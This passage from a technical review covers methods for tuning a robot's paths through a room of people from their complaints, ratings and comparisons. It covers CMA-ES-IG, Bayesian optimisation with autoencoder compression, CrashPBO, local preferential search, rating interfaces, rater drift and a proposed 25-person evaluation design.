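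They then showed the results to people online and analysed the answers of 113 who watched every video to the end. When participants rated the robots one at a time, with collisions marked, SortCMA's robot was the best or about equal to the best in all four scenes. When they ranked the robots side by side, without collision marks, it won clearly in one scene and tied for first in another. In the other two, between 69% and 81% of participants preferred the program's default settings, and 73% preferred settings tuned by formula. The missing collision marks may partly explain the weaker results. The participants also wanted different things from the people who did the tuning, which would be a problem for any robot that learns from one person but works around many.

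Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, try to make the candidates easier to tell apart. Ordinary CMA-ES draws most candidates from near the centre of its sampling distribution, so they often look alike and people rank them unreliably. CMA-ES-IG (IG for "information gain") draws many samples, groups them into a few clusters and shows people only the centre of each cluster. Large changes serve a similar purpose in the Duke method, because two paths on the same side of a cut point get the same answer.

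In a simulation, 100 artificial users each ranked four candidates 30 times. The researchers scored how closely the learned preferences matched the true ones, averaged over all 30 rankings, with 1 as a perfect match. With 4 dimensions, a method that chose candidates purely for information gain scored highest, at 0.93, against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 dimensions, CMA-ES-IG scored 0.52, ordinary CMA-ES 0.46 and the information method 0.37. CMA-ES-IG also showed users better candidates on average at every size. All three methods scored lower as the number of dimensions grew. The largest problem tested is about as big as a 15-waypoint path.

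The researchers then had 14 people teach a robot arm to hand over objects and teach a small tabletop robot to express emotions through gestures. Each person tried all three methods, ranking three movements at a time.

| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Ease of use (0–8) | Overall rank (0 = last, 2 = first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
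| Information gain only | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People preferred CMA-ES-IG even though the search spaces had only four and six dimensions, where the information method had learned more accurately in simulation. The information method keeps choosing movements to learn from users' answers, so users may see little improvement in the movements even as the program's estimate gets better. The participants were all university students, and the scores measure how they felt about teaching the robot, not how good its final movements were.

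*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) gives a mathematical guarantee for a related search that estimates a slope from rankings alone, whether people rank all the options or choose between two. For a group of people, a planner would still need a rule for combining their rankings, and a ranking does not show whether even the best path is acceptable. The planner could use rankings to decide how to change the path, then ask for complaints to decide when to stop.

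## Searching with a model of past answers

Bayesian optimisation fits a model to all the answers, so a complaint on the first run can still affect the choice of the thirtieth path. A search that moves one step at a time uses each answer once and then discards it. Zhou and colleagues also chose Bayesian optimisation because it can try very different paths as well as small changes to the current one, which makes it less likely to get stuck in a local minimum.

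The main obstacle is the number of coordinates. If two 20-waypoint paths are 1 unit apart at every waypoint, the squared distance between them is 20. The covariance from the lane example then gives them a similarity of exp(−20/2), or about 0.00005, so the model treats them as unrelated. Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with a few more random trials than there are numbers to tune. With four extra, for example, a 20-waypoint path with 40 coordinates would need 44 trials, while a five-number description would need 9. Zhou and colleagues therefore compress each path to five numbers.

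### From random paths to the next query

Two steps take place before anyone judges a path:

1. A rapidly exploring random tree, a planner that grows branches towards randomly chosen points, generates a large number of drivable, obstacle-free paths.
2. The program trains an autoencoder on these paths. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder E turns a path's 40 coordinates into a code z of five numbers, and the decoder D turns a code back into a path. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the sum of ‖x − D(E(x))‖² over all the paths.

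After collecting scores for some random starting paths, the program repeats these steps:

3. It encodes every path people have judged and fits a Gaussian process to the codes and scores.
4. It picks the next code with the κ rule.
5. It decodes that code into a reference trajectory, which the motion planner corrects.
6. People judge the corrected path. The program adds the penalties for length and tracking error and stores the result.
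7. After a set number of queries, it retrains the autoencoder and the Gaussian process.

The first two steps need no human answers, and the program can reuse their result for other journeys by shifting, rotating and stretching the decoded paths to fit a new start and goal.

Retraining uses a reconstruction loss and a likelihood loss, which is low when the model explains the scores well. The decoder is trained only on the reconstruction loss, the Gaussian process's two constants only on the likelihood loss, and the encoder on the sum of both. Suppose two paths differ by one small sidestep, so they have almost the same code, but one draws no complaints and the other six. A smooth function cannot fit both scores, so the likelihood loss pushes the two codes apart.

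### Why compression can exclude the best path

The decoder can produce only paths that five numbers can describe, and its initial training determines which paths those are by distance rather than comfort. Suppose a path would satisfy everyone if it stepped 1 unit to the side at two waypoints. Leaving out the sidestep adds only 2 to the squared reconstruction error, while leaving out a broad bend that moves 18 waypoints by 3 units adds 162. An autoencoder limited to five numbers will therefore tend to keep broad bends and drop sidesteps. If no code produces the sidestep, more queries will not find it unless the motion planner happens to add it.

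A related reason, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that the random training paths do not include every possible path. They retrain the autoencoder to correct this, but retraining cannot guarantee that the best path becomes available. People's answers affect the decoder only indirectly, through the codes, and the decoder is trained to reproduce paths the robot has already driven, whether or not people liked them. There are also few answers to learn from. The first version of the paper describes the encoder as a single layer, which would have 205 parameters, but 30 queries provide only 30 scores.

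Other ways to shrink the problem need different assumptions. Splitting the objective into several simpler functions requires knowing something about its structure. Stenger and colleagues describe robotics research that used simulations to design the covariance and reduced one search from 50 numbers to 2. They also report that assuming scores change slowly with each input works well in large problems. In the example above, increasing the length scale from 1 to 4.5 would raise the similarity of the two paths from 0.00005 to 0.61. A longer length scale keeps every path available but makes sharp changes in people's answers harder to represent.

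### What the simulation found

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 room with two square obstacles and 25 people at fixed, randomly chosen positions. Each search began with five random paths, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared three ways of training the autoencoder.

| Variant | Learns from random paths first | Retrains on judged paths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
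| Supervised | no | yes | slow start, but eventually overtook the unsupervised variant |
| Unsupervised | yes | no | fast start, then got stuck on mediocre paths |
| Semi-supervised | yes | yes | best of the three |

The semi-supervised variant began to improve faster after about 10 queries and outperformed the other two within 30. The researchers present the comparison as curves and do not quantify the advantage. Adding the tracking penalty helped all three variants, especially the supervised one. The supervised variant's decoder starts with random weights, so at first it proposes many paths that hit obstacles or that the robot cannot drive.

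After 50 queries, the semi-supervised search produced paths that satisfied most people in each of the four example rooms. The first version of the paper says that the method finds "the globally optimal trajectory" faster than the alternatives. The shortened version says only that it reduces discomfort faster. This claim is easier to justify because the experiment did not establish the best possible path.

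The comparison supports training on random paths and then retraining on judged ones. But all three variants used the same formulas to generate answers, the same mix of complaints and ratings, and the same ordinary regression, so the experiment does not show whether ratings help more than complaints for the same number of queries, or whether a likelihood designed for discrete answers would work better. The simulated people also never made mistakes, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would work with inconsistent answers from real people.

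Zhou and colleagues also do not report comparing the search with randomly chosen paths. They say that it needs about as many queries as the group's zeroth-order method, but they do not report testing the two in the same rooms.

### Details to check when implementing it

The published pseudocode returns the path from the last query, which may not be the best one people have judged. In the lane example with κ set to 3, the third query is lane 5. If that were the last query, the robot would use lane 5 even if everyone disliked it. Stenger and colleagues recommend returning the option with the lowest posterior mean among those already tried. When answers are noisy, this is safer than returning the one with the best observed score, which may be due to chance.

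The pseudocode also stores each corrected path with a score that depends on the uncorrected reference. In the earlier obstacle example, requests for positions 0.2 and 0.5 were both corrected to 1. People would give the same answers both times, but the tracking penalties would be 0.8ρ and 0.5ρ, so the program would store two different scores for position 1. A Gaussian process without noise cannot fit both, because its covariance matrix would have two identical rows and so no inverse. Both scores would also make position 1 look worse than it is, since a direct request for it has no tracking penalty.

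One remedy is to store the full score with the reference. Another is to have the Gaussian process predict only people's answers to the corrected path and to calculate the penalties separately, which the planner can do for any candidate without asking anyone. The penalty did help in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, so either their code differs from the pseudocode or even a distorted penalty is useful.

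Correction can also change a path's code. The program may choose one code but store the result under another, so its uncertainty about the first code stays high and it may choose that code again. The program should check that the corrected path is new before the robot drives it.

The likelihood loss in both versions of the paper also lacks the usual factor of one half on its first term. If the code contains the same error, the fitted variance will be twice as large as it should be and the standard deviations 1.41 times as large. The search would then explore more than the designer intended.

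### Choosing a path when many answers tie

Most rules for choosing the next query assume that scores can improve by any amount. If only complaints count and the best path so far drew one complaint, the only possible improvement is a path that draws none. Expected improvement, a widely used rule, averages how far a new score would fall below the best so far, counting worse scores as zero. It can favour a path that has almost no chance of helping:

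| Candidate | Predicted complaints | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Chance of no complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-looking path | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.003% |
| Uncertain path | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.098 | 7.7% |

In the last column, any predicted value below 0.5 counts as no complaints. The rule selects the safe-looking path because it scores a fall from 1 complaint to 0.9 as an improvement, even though such a fall cannot happen.

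A program that models each person's latent discomfort can instead calculate the chance that nobody complains. The path with the highest chance may not be the one with the fewest expected complaints. Suppose one path has a 50% chance of bothering one person. Another passes four colleagues who stand together, with a 20% chance of bothering all four and an 80% chance of bothering none. The first path has fewer expected complaints (0.5 against 0.8), but the second is more likely to satisfy everyone. If the search can end as soon as it finds an acceptable path, the second is the better one to try.

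When many paths have the same score, how far the robot's next path should depart from them depends on what that score is. If every path so far has been rated 5, the robot should try something very different, because a small change will probably produce another 5. If no path so far has drawn complaints, a large change can't lower the count and might raise it. The κ rule treats both cases the same way, because when the means are similar it chooses the path whose score is most uncertain.

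Some paths that draw no complaints are better choices than others. In the earlier probit example, neither lane 3 nor lane 4 drew a complaint, but the model ranks lane 4 higher because it is farther from the lanes that did. The program could also break the tie by path length, which requires no further answers, or by asking for ratings of only the tied paths.

The rule should judge each candidate by the path people would see. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study a similar problem with assistive devices. The program chooses the device's settings, but users judge an outcome that also depends on their own bodies, so a comparison that looks informative may be impossible to produce. Their method learns to predict each setting's outcome, then picks the setting expected to reduce uncertainty most across a group of options near the boundary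 between better and worse than the previous trial. In simulations, it learned preferences from fewer queries than a rule that chose the comparison predicted to be most informative. A path planner has an easier task because it can compute each candidate's exact path by running the motion planner.

### When to stop

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm always uses its whole query budget. Stenger and colleagues describe this as common practice, as is stopping when performance is good enough. Other rules end the search when the model predicts little further gain. With complaints and ratings, a designer can define "good enough" before the search begins, for example as no complaints and no rating above 1.

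A single run without complaints cannot establish that a path meets this standard, but 14 in a row would be good evidence. A path with a 20% chance of drawing at least one complaint on each run would get through 14 independent runs without any only 4% of the time. The robot can stop searching, make the remaining runs as ordinary deliveries, and start searching again if complaints return.

Looking for a better path is more worthwhile the more often the robot will use it. Suppose the current path causes an average of 0.5 complaints per run, and testing a new one would cause 2, which is 1.5 more. If the test has a 10% chance of finding a path that bothers nobody, it saves an average of 0.05 complaints on every later run. The test is then worthwhile only if the robot will make more than 30 later runs before people move or change their minds.

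### Combining complaints with comparisons

Once several paths draw no complaints, comparisons can show which one people prefer. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, a method that combines the two kinds of answer. The user compares pairs of trials and can also report any trial as a "crash", meaning either a real crash or behaviour the user strongly dislikes. A crash report can therefore work like a complaint.

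The method fits a Gaussian process to latent utility, using the same kind of comparison likelihood as ROIAL but with the normal curve in place of the sigmoid. Whenever the user reports a crash, the program adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to every successful one. If 5 of 20 trials crash, the program adds 5 × 15 = 75 comparisons. These comparisons lower the predicted utility of settings near the crashed ones, so the search tends to avoid them. The designer does not have to choose a penalty for crashes or fit a second model.

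Menn and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions with one to eight inputs, where about half of the possible settings caused a crash. They also varied what the user compared each new trial with.

| New trial compared with | Crash rate, ordinary method | Crash rate, CrashPBO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trial so far | 30% | 11% | 63% |
| Previous trial | 34% | 17% | 50% |
| Another new trial | 18% | 12% | 33% |

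The headline figure of a 63% reduction comes from the first row. Comparing with the best trial also led to the best final settings, although crash reports improved them only slightly (0.87 against 0.85 on a normalised scale).

They then tried CrashPBO on three robots:

- Three lab members each tuned two timing settings for a small quadcopter's backflip over 15 trials. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Each had two or three crashes. A crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 for a successful one.
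- On a motorised pendulum with three settings, 4 of 20 attempts to swing it upright failed, compared with 8 for the ordinary method and 9 for random settings. With a small weight added, the failures were 6, 8 and 12. The user also rejected four successful attempts in the first test as too aggressive.
- On a self-balancing unicycle robot with four settings, a user drove a figure of eight and crossed a ramp, with 20 trials for each task. The user reported four crashes in the first task and three in the second. All three ramp "crashes" were complaints that the robot turned too slowly.

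The pendulum results are encouraging, but chance could explain a difference of a few failures in 20 trials. The ramp test is the most similar to planning paths in a room of people, because the user rejected behaviour that had caused no physical failure.

The method would be harder to use with a large group. If any complaint counts as a crash, nearly every path in a crowded room may crash. CrashPBO does not compare crashed trials with each other, so it would not rank a path that bothers one person above a path that bothers twenty. It also needs at least one successful trial to begin. An accidental complaint could also mislead the search, because after 15 successful trials it adds 15 artificial comparisons against a path that may have been fine. These problems are smaller with one user, or late in a search when most paths draw no complaints. Users still have to pick a winner in every comparison,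 because the researchers leave a "cannot decide" option to future work.

### Staying near a good path

Searching the whole space becomes inefficient as the number of settings grows. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) instead searches near the best option found so far. Its most reliable method, TuRPBO, keeps a box around that option and tests candidates inside it. A candidate that wins its comparison becomes the new centre. The box doubles in width after a run of wins and halves after a run of losses. Another method, PrefSQP, uses comparisons to estimate the slope and curvature of the utility function, then moves in the direction that looks best.

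The researchers tested these methods on two simulated walking robots, with a formula in place of a person. Hopper has 33 settings and Walker2D has 102. The table shows the best score each method found and the sum of its scores over the whole search, both averaged over 10 runs, where higher is better.

| Method | Hopper, best | Hopper, sum | Walker2D, best | Walker2D, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread trials | 360 | 4,888 | 113 | −6,580 |
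| qEUBO (searches everywhere) | 629 | 7,324 | 122 | −6,975 |
| GLISp (searches everywhere) | 630 | 17,457 | 112 | −5,921 |
| PrefSQP (local) | 427 | 81,884 | 202 | 31,895 |
| TuRPBO (local) | 768 | 91,796 | 275 | 37,517 |

The sums matter for a robot among people because they experience the bad trials as well as the final result. On Hopper, PrefSQP found a worse final option than either global method, but its trials were much better on average. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 305 for TuRPBO's best Hopper score.

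Each of these searches started from a good setting, the best of 165 random trials for Hopper or 510 for Walker2D. When they started from just two random options, the slope-based methods ended with worse settings than random search, and TuRPBO did no better than random search on Hopper. A delivery robot could start from an ordinary planner's shortest path, which would reach the goal but might bother many people along the way.

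The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. After the starting trials, Menn and colleagues allowed 10 trials per setting, which would mean 400 trials for a path with 40 coordinates. At the same rate, a five-number code would need 50, the number Zhou and colleagues used for their example paths. Local search could therefore be combined with compression, though it could then find only paths that the decoder can produce.

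Ties could also make a local search narrow too soon. If two paths seem the same to people and the program counts that as a loss, TuRPBO's box will shrink, and the next candidates will be even harder to tell apart. One of the slope-based methods avoids very small changes by keeping its test points at least 5% of a setting's range from the centre. For a robot path, the smallest useful change depends on people's cut points, so a program that keeps getting ties should try larger changes before smaller ones.

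## Collecting answers from real people and checking the result

Most of the searches described so far used formulas to generate the answers. Real people need time to answer, and they get tired. The designer also has to decide how to ask them, because the question format affects how long they take and how consistently they answer.

### Single ratings, pairs and lists

The largest comparison of formats comes from outside robotics. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 360 people recruited online in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022 and posted in October 2026. Half of the people guided a program that summarised news articles, and half guided one that adjusted the colours of photographs. Each program had four or five settings, and Bayesian optimisation chose new values after every round. Participants who were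 satisfied could stop after four or more rounds, and the program stopped after 20.

Each person used one of six interfaces:

- a slider for rating one option
- a choice between two options, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several options
- a ranking of several options without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties on labelled levels from "terrible" to "excellent", which also recorded how far apart the options were

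Single ratings needed the most rounds in both tasks. They also took longer per round than pairs for photographs, but not for texts. Lists took longer per round because people had more to judge. By the researchers' fitted models, a labelled ranking took about 1.7 times as long per round as a pair for texts, and about three times as long for photographs. Pairs and labelled rankings both needed about 7 rounds per text and 9 per photograph.

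The results on satisfaction are less clear. For texts, average satisfaction was 57 out of 100 with single ratings and 64 with pairs. Ou and colleagues describe this difference as not significant in one place and significant in another. For photographs, they found no significant difference. People were about equally satisfied with pairs and with the labelled ranking.

Ou and colleagues advise against single ratings when people judge many options in sequence, and they recommend the labelled ranking overall. It led to options that people seemed to like more for photographs, but comparing pairs did better for texts, according to their results table. The rating and ranking interfaces used different optimisers, which may explain some of the differences.

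Only some of this transfers to robots. People can look back and forth between several photographs, but someone in a room sees one run at a time, and every extra option takes another minute of driving. Showing people a list of options is therefore practical only if they judge recordings or drawings on a screen, which may feel very different from having a robot roll past. Each participant was also adjusting a result to suit themselves, whereas a robot's path affects everyone in the room.

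Two details of the interfaces would be easy to copy. "I don't know" should be a separate answer from the middle of the scale, and the screen could show raters where they placed recent paths. Ou and colleagues suspect that the labelled ranking worked well partly because it reminded people of their earlier ratings.

### A slider for comparing robot paths

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people compare two robot trajectories by moving a slider towards the better one. The alternative was a choice with three answers: the first trajectory, the second, or "about equal". (A strict choice without "about equal" did slightly worse in simulation.) They model the slider's position as

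position = (reward of P − reward of Q) / s + noise,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Here s is the difference in reward at which a person moves the slider all the way. The program estimates s along with the person's preferences, so it can allow for someone who rarely leaves the middle of the scale.

In simulation, 284 artificial users with different preferences and slider habits each answered 20 questions about a driving task. The table shows how closely the learned preferences matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

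| How the program chose its questions | Choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected information gain | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Largest possible regret | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| At random | 0.63 | 0.77 |

With the most informative questions, the slider reached 0.81 after only ten answers, slightly better than choices did after 20. But the driving trajectories learned from choices still earned 98% of the best possible reward, compared with 100% for those learned from the slider.

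The researchers then asked people to teach a robot how to serve a drink. Eighteen people tried both formats with random questions and 14 tried both with informative questions, answering ten questions per method. The program then predicted ten more slider answers. Its score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to those answers, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Measure | Choice | Slider |
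|---|---|---|
| Prediction score, random questions | −51.2 | −36.2 |
| Prediction score, informative questions | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| Final trajectory, random questions (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Final trajectory, informative questions (1–5) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of use, random questions (1–5) | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Ease of use, informative questions (1–5) | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The slider predicted people's answers better in both experiments and in a smaller check where the test answers included choices. However, the slider had 21 positions, and if the scores use natural logarithms, a program that gave every position equal probability would score −30.4. Only the slider with informative questions scored better than that, by a small margin. People's answers were also noisier than in the main simulation. A pilot with three people suggested a standard deviation of 0.35, or three and a half steps of the slider, compared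 with the 0.1 assumed for the artificial users.

People found choices easier than the slider, and neither format led to significantly better final trajectories. A robot that needs only one good path may therefore do just as well with choices. The slider is more useful if the program also has to predict how people will react to mediocre paths.

### Ratings and the number of levels

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots using people's ratings of short video clips. Twenty people each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. They averaged 14.0 ratings and 8.7 comparisons per minute, or about 420 ratings and 260 comparisons per half hour. The ratings had two levels, "good" and "bad", so neither format could provide more than 1 bit of information per answer.

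With seven people per task, ratings worked about as well as choices on one task and as well or better on another. Participants found ratings less demanding but liked both formats equally. Hindemith and colleagues' cup-and-ball experiment favoured choices over star ratings, so neither format is always better.

Ratings would lose much of their speed advantage in a room, where a run takes about a minute instead of the one or two seconds of a clip. They would save time mainly by avoiding a second run, but comparing each path with the previous one avoids it too.

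To find out how many levels a rating scale should have, one of the researchers rated clips on scales of two to eight levels, three times each. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to give each level a meaning when there are too many. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one expert rater on one task.

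Later work has not found a consistent best number of rating levels. In *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), going from three levels to six raised the original method's average return from 633 to 798 on a two-legged walking task, but cut it from 454 to 200 on a four-legged one. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a script as the rater and found that more levels helped on the four-legged task, where the return was 149 with two levels and 478 with six under their recommended noise setting. A script cannot get confused by a long scale, so something else must cause at least part of the effect. Rose and colleagues blame unbalanced data, because people rate most clips early on, when the robot performs poorly and the upper levels stay nearly empty. They also found that ordinary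 training settings and the positions of the boundaries between levels made a large difference.

Wu and colleagues also propose steering the robot away from low-rated behaviour, most strongly from the worst. This improved the average return in 22 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain, 226%, is probably a mistake, because the four-legged robot's score in that row is identical, including the standard error, to one of the two-legged robot's scores.

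Another solution is to let people choose their own number of levels. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) did this with eight people, who used 4 to 12 levels. Their method, R4, repeatedly draws one trajectory from each level and penalises the model if its ranking of them differs from the person's. It needs no boundaries between levels and does not assume that levels are equally spaced. With the same human ratings, R4 learned faster and achieved higher returns than White and colleagues' method on both tasks tested. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

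A designer who wants one scale for everyone can have people rate a few paths twice on scales of different lengths before the search begins, to check how consistent their ratings are. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) recommends a similar check for AI raters. In one task, a model rated more consistently with three levels than with two or four.

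### Ratings compared and combined with other feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared simulated ratings from 1 to 10 with five other types of simulated feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. It used about 10,000 examples of each type per task, far more than people in a room could give.

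No type of feedback was best in all ten tasks. The two types based on groups of situations generally did best, though demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. Noise reduced accuracy more for reward models learned from ratings and comparisons than for those learned from group scores, possibly because each group score averages over many situations. A more accurate reward model did not reliably make the robot perform better, so a planner's predictions and the paths it chooses need separate tests.

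The researchers also trained a robot on the average of all six reward models. On one running task this matched the best single type, but on a walking task it did no better than the average type. Giving more weight to the more certain models did not solve the problem. The result does not rule out combining complaints with ratings, because averaging separate models is different from fitting one latent function to several kinds of answer. But it is a reason to test complaints and ratings separately as well as together.

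### Faults to expect in the answers

People use rating scales differently, and someone who is strict in one format may be lenient in another. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), two reviewers scored recordings of the same AI agent. One gave graded scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other on the same batches, yet flagged critical failures in only 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the other. A planner can detect such differences by having everyone judge some of the same paths. It should then fit separate cut points for each person's ratings and complaints, because a single leniency correction per person would be wrong for one of the two. Separate cut points will not help much with someone who gives nearly everything the same rating, like participant 2 in the touch study.

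Drift is a change in a person's standards over time. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people who watch a robot or program learn may reward it for trying at first and expect results later, so the same behaviour gets a lower score. A steady rise or fall in ratings of an unchanged path is a sign of drift. *Reliability of AI Agents* could not distinguish a drift shared by both reviewers from a real change in the agent. A robot can avoid that problem by driving exactly the same path again. If the average rating of a repeated path falls from 2.0 to 1.4 during a session, the planner can add 0.3 to ratings from halfway through and 0.6 to those at the end.

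Repeated questions can also separate drift from random inconsistency. If a person's answers differ more often an hour apart than five minutes apart, their standards are drifting, whereas equal disagreement at both intervals means the person is inconsistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found both among 404 people who answered some of the same questions about patients in several sessions. Answers were less stable on harder questions, and models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions differed more the further apart the sessions were.

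Some drift in people's answers reflects a real change in comfort, and the planner should not correct for it. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites research in which people let a robot come closer after the first one or two sessions. For a robot that will stay in the room for months, later answers are the better guide.

Tired people may answer faster, repeat the same answer and contradict themselves more, even if their average rating stays the same. Shorter sessions and breaks help, as does varying the order of the methods so that people aren't always most tired when they rate the same one. White and colleagues gave participants a 10-minute break between the two formats. *CRED* (2026), a study of comparisons between robot trajectories, limited each person to three methods and six questions per task. Ou and colleagues excluded people who spent less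 than 3 seconds on a text or less than 1 second on a photograph. After this and other quality checks, they kept 360 of 635 participants.

The previous path can also influence an answer, as may have happened in Neggers and colleagues' corridor. A designer can estimate this contrast effect with

rating = person's average + effect of this path + c × effect of the previous path.

If a bad path makes the next one seem better, c is negative. With c = −0.2, a path's rating drops by 1 when the path before it is 5 levels worse. To estimate c, the designer has to show the same path after different ones. Everyone in a room sees the same sequence, so the order has to vary between groups or between repeats. Once c has been estimated, the planner can subtract the last term from each rating.

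When complaints are voluntary, only the people who were most bothered may complain. To check this, the robot can repeat the same paths and ask everyone whether they were bothered. Suppose ten runs produce 8 voluntary complaints, and ten more runs of the same paths produce 20 when the robot asks. About 40% of bothered people then complain without being asked, so 4 voluntary complaints would correspond to about 10 bothered people. This corrects the total but doesn't identify who stayed silent, and the percentage is probably higher for serious intrusions than for minor ones.

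### Whether a fixed disc is realistic

The complaint zones in both Duke simulations are discs with sharp edges. Studies of how close people choose to stand to a robot suggest that one radius for everyone would be badly wrong. In *Come Closer* (2023), people interacting with a stationary robot receptionist without speaking stood between 0.23 and 2.08 metres away. The largest distance is nine times the smallest, so a disc with that radius would cover about 80 times as much floor. Luo and colleagues' simulated radii range only from 0.3 to 0.7 units, a factor of 2.3.

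These distances overstate how much people's tolerance varies. The two extremes come from different versions of the robot, one introverted and one extroverted. Someone who stands 2 metres away may also not mind standing closer. Choosing where to stand is also different from judging a robot that drives past.

Comfortable distance also depends on the type of robot. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), people came within 48 centimetres of a small robot on average, much closer than the 80 centimetres between centres that Neggers and colleagues recommended for a passing humanoid. *SensHRPS* (2025) reviews research in which preferred distances also varied with the robot's direction of movement and social role, and it concludes that comfortable distances are hard to generalise. Several of these studies link distance to personality, but to different traits. *A proxemics game*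 cites evidence that timid and nervous people keep greater distances, while the small-robot study found greater distances among agreeable and conscientious people. A personality questionnaire is therefore unlikely to replace asking people about actual paths.

The small-robot study also shows why a sharp boundary can cause trouble. The robot leaned back when someone crossed from its personal zone into the closer, intimate zone, so when some people stood right at the border, it rocked back and forth. A planner that treats a person's radius as exact could similarly switch back and forth between two routes when the path is close to the edge.

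A disc is still a reasonable first guess for suggesting paths if each person has their own radius, the edge is gradual, and the planner updates both from people's answers. It is less suitable for testing a planner, because if the simulated people and the planner's model both use discs, good results show only that the planner can find discs.

### A test with 25 people

A test can detect most of these faults if the designer plans the repeats in advance. One design could divide 25 people into five groups of five, each in a room with a different layout. In each group, four people work at desks and one waits for supplies, the same 20-to-5 split overall as in Zhou and colleagues' simulation. Five people are easier to satisfy than 25, but using five rooms provides five separate tests of the planner instead of one.

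After each run, everyone reports whether the path bothered them ("yes", "no" or "I didn't notice") and rates it from 0 to 5. Collecting both answers from everyone lets the designer separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of what people want. The designer sets λ, κ and all other settings before the test, using simulations and a pilot group, so that every person and layout in the test is new to the planner.

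| Purpose | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| Practice, not analysed | 4 |
| Search with the planner | 30 |
| Search with the shortest-path baseline | 30 |
| Shortest path, spread over both sessions | 8 |
| Repeats of other paths already judged | 8 |
| Final comparison, 6 runs of each search's chosen path | 12 |
| The previous group's two chosen paths, 4 runs each | 8 |
| Total | 100 |

If each run takes 75 seconds, including the time to answer, a group needs 125 minutes, or two sessions of about an hour each. The planner searches in one session and the baseline in the other, and the order alternates between groups. The five groups together need 500 runs and about 10.4 hours of robot time. They provide 2,500 answers about discomfort and 2,500 ratings.

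The shortest path alone is too weak a baseline because it uses no answers from people. The baseline therefore also gets 30 queries. It tries the shortest path and 29 random variations of it, then keeps the path with the best total. If the planner cannot beat this baseline, its model of people's answers is not helping.

A path can draw no complaints by luck, so the final comparison between the two searches uses new runs of the two chosen paths, in random order. If each person in a group had an independent 10% chance of complaining about any path, 59% of runs would draw no complaints. About 18 of the 30 paths would look perfect, even though none was better than the others.

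The repeats measure how consistently each person answers. Simple agreement is misleading when complaints are rare, because two unrelated answers will usually match. A common correction is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Someone who complains about 20% of paths would give the same answer twice 68% of the time by chance. If their answers actually match 84% of the time, kappa is 0.5, halfway between random and perfectly consistent. Agreement can be low. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A planner would learn little from such answers, so the designer should report consistency alongside the results.

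A study should also report complaints and ratings separately, because very different mixtures of the two can give the same weighted total. It should include missing answers and complaints made during the search, because a method that annoys everyone 30 times before finding a good path may not be worth using.

The last row of the budget is for testing whether a path suits people who had no part in choosing it. Each new group first sits in the previous group's places, does the same tasks and judges the two chosen paths there. The first group uses the pilot group's room. If the newcomers complain much more, the search has fitted the path to particular people, and the robot will need to search again when the occupants change. New layouts test whether the search itself still works when the furniture and seats move. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) offers a model for this kind of check.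 Ten people answered 20 questions of each of two types, then compared the resulting trajectories in ten test environments.

The final comparison gives 150 answers about discomfort for each method, but these come from only 25 people in five rooms, so they are not independent. A cautious analysis counts the rooms in which the planner beat the baseline. If the two methods were equally good and there were no ties, the planner would win in all five rooms 3% of the time and in at least four 19% of the time. Five groups are therefore enough to confirm an advantage that appears in every room. Confirming a smaller or less consistent advantage would require more groups, not more runs with the same people.
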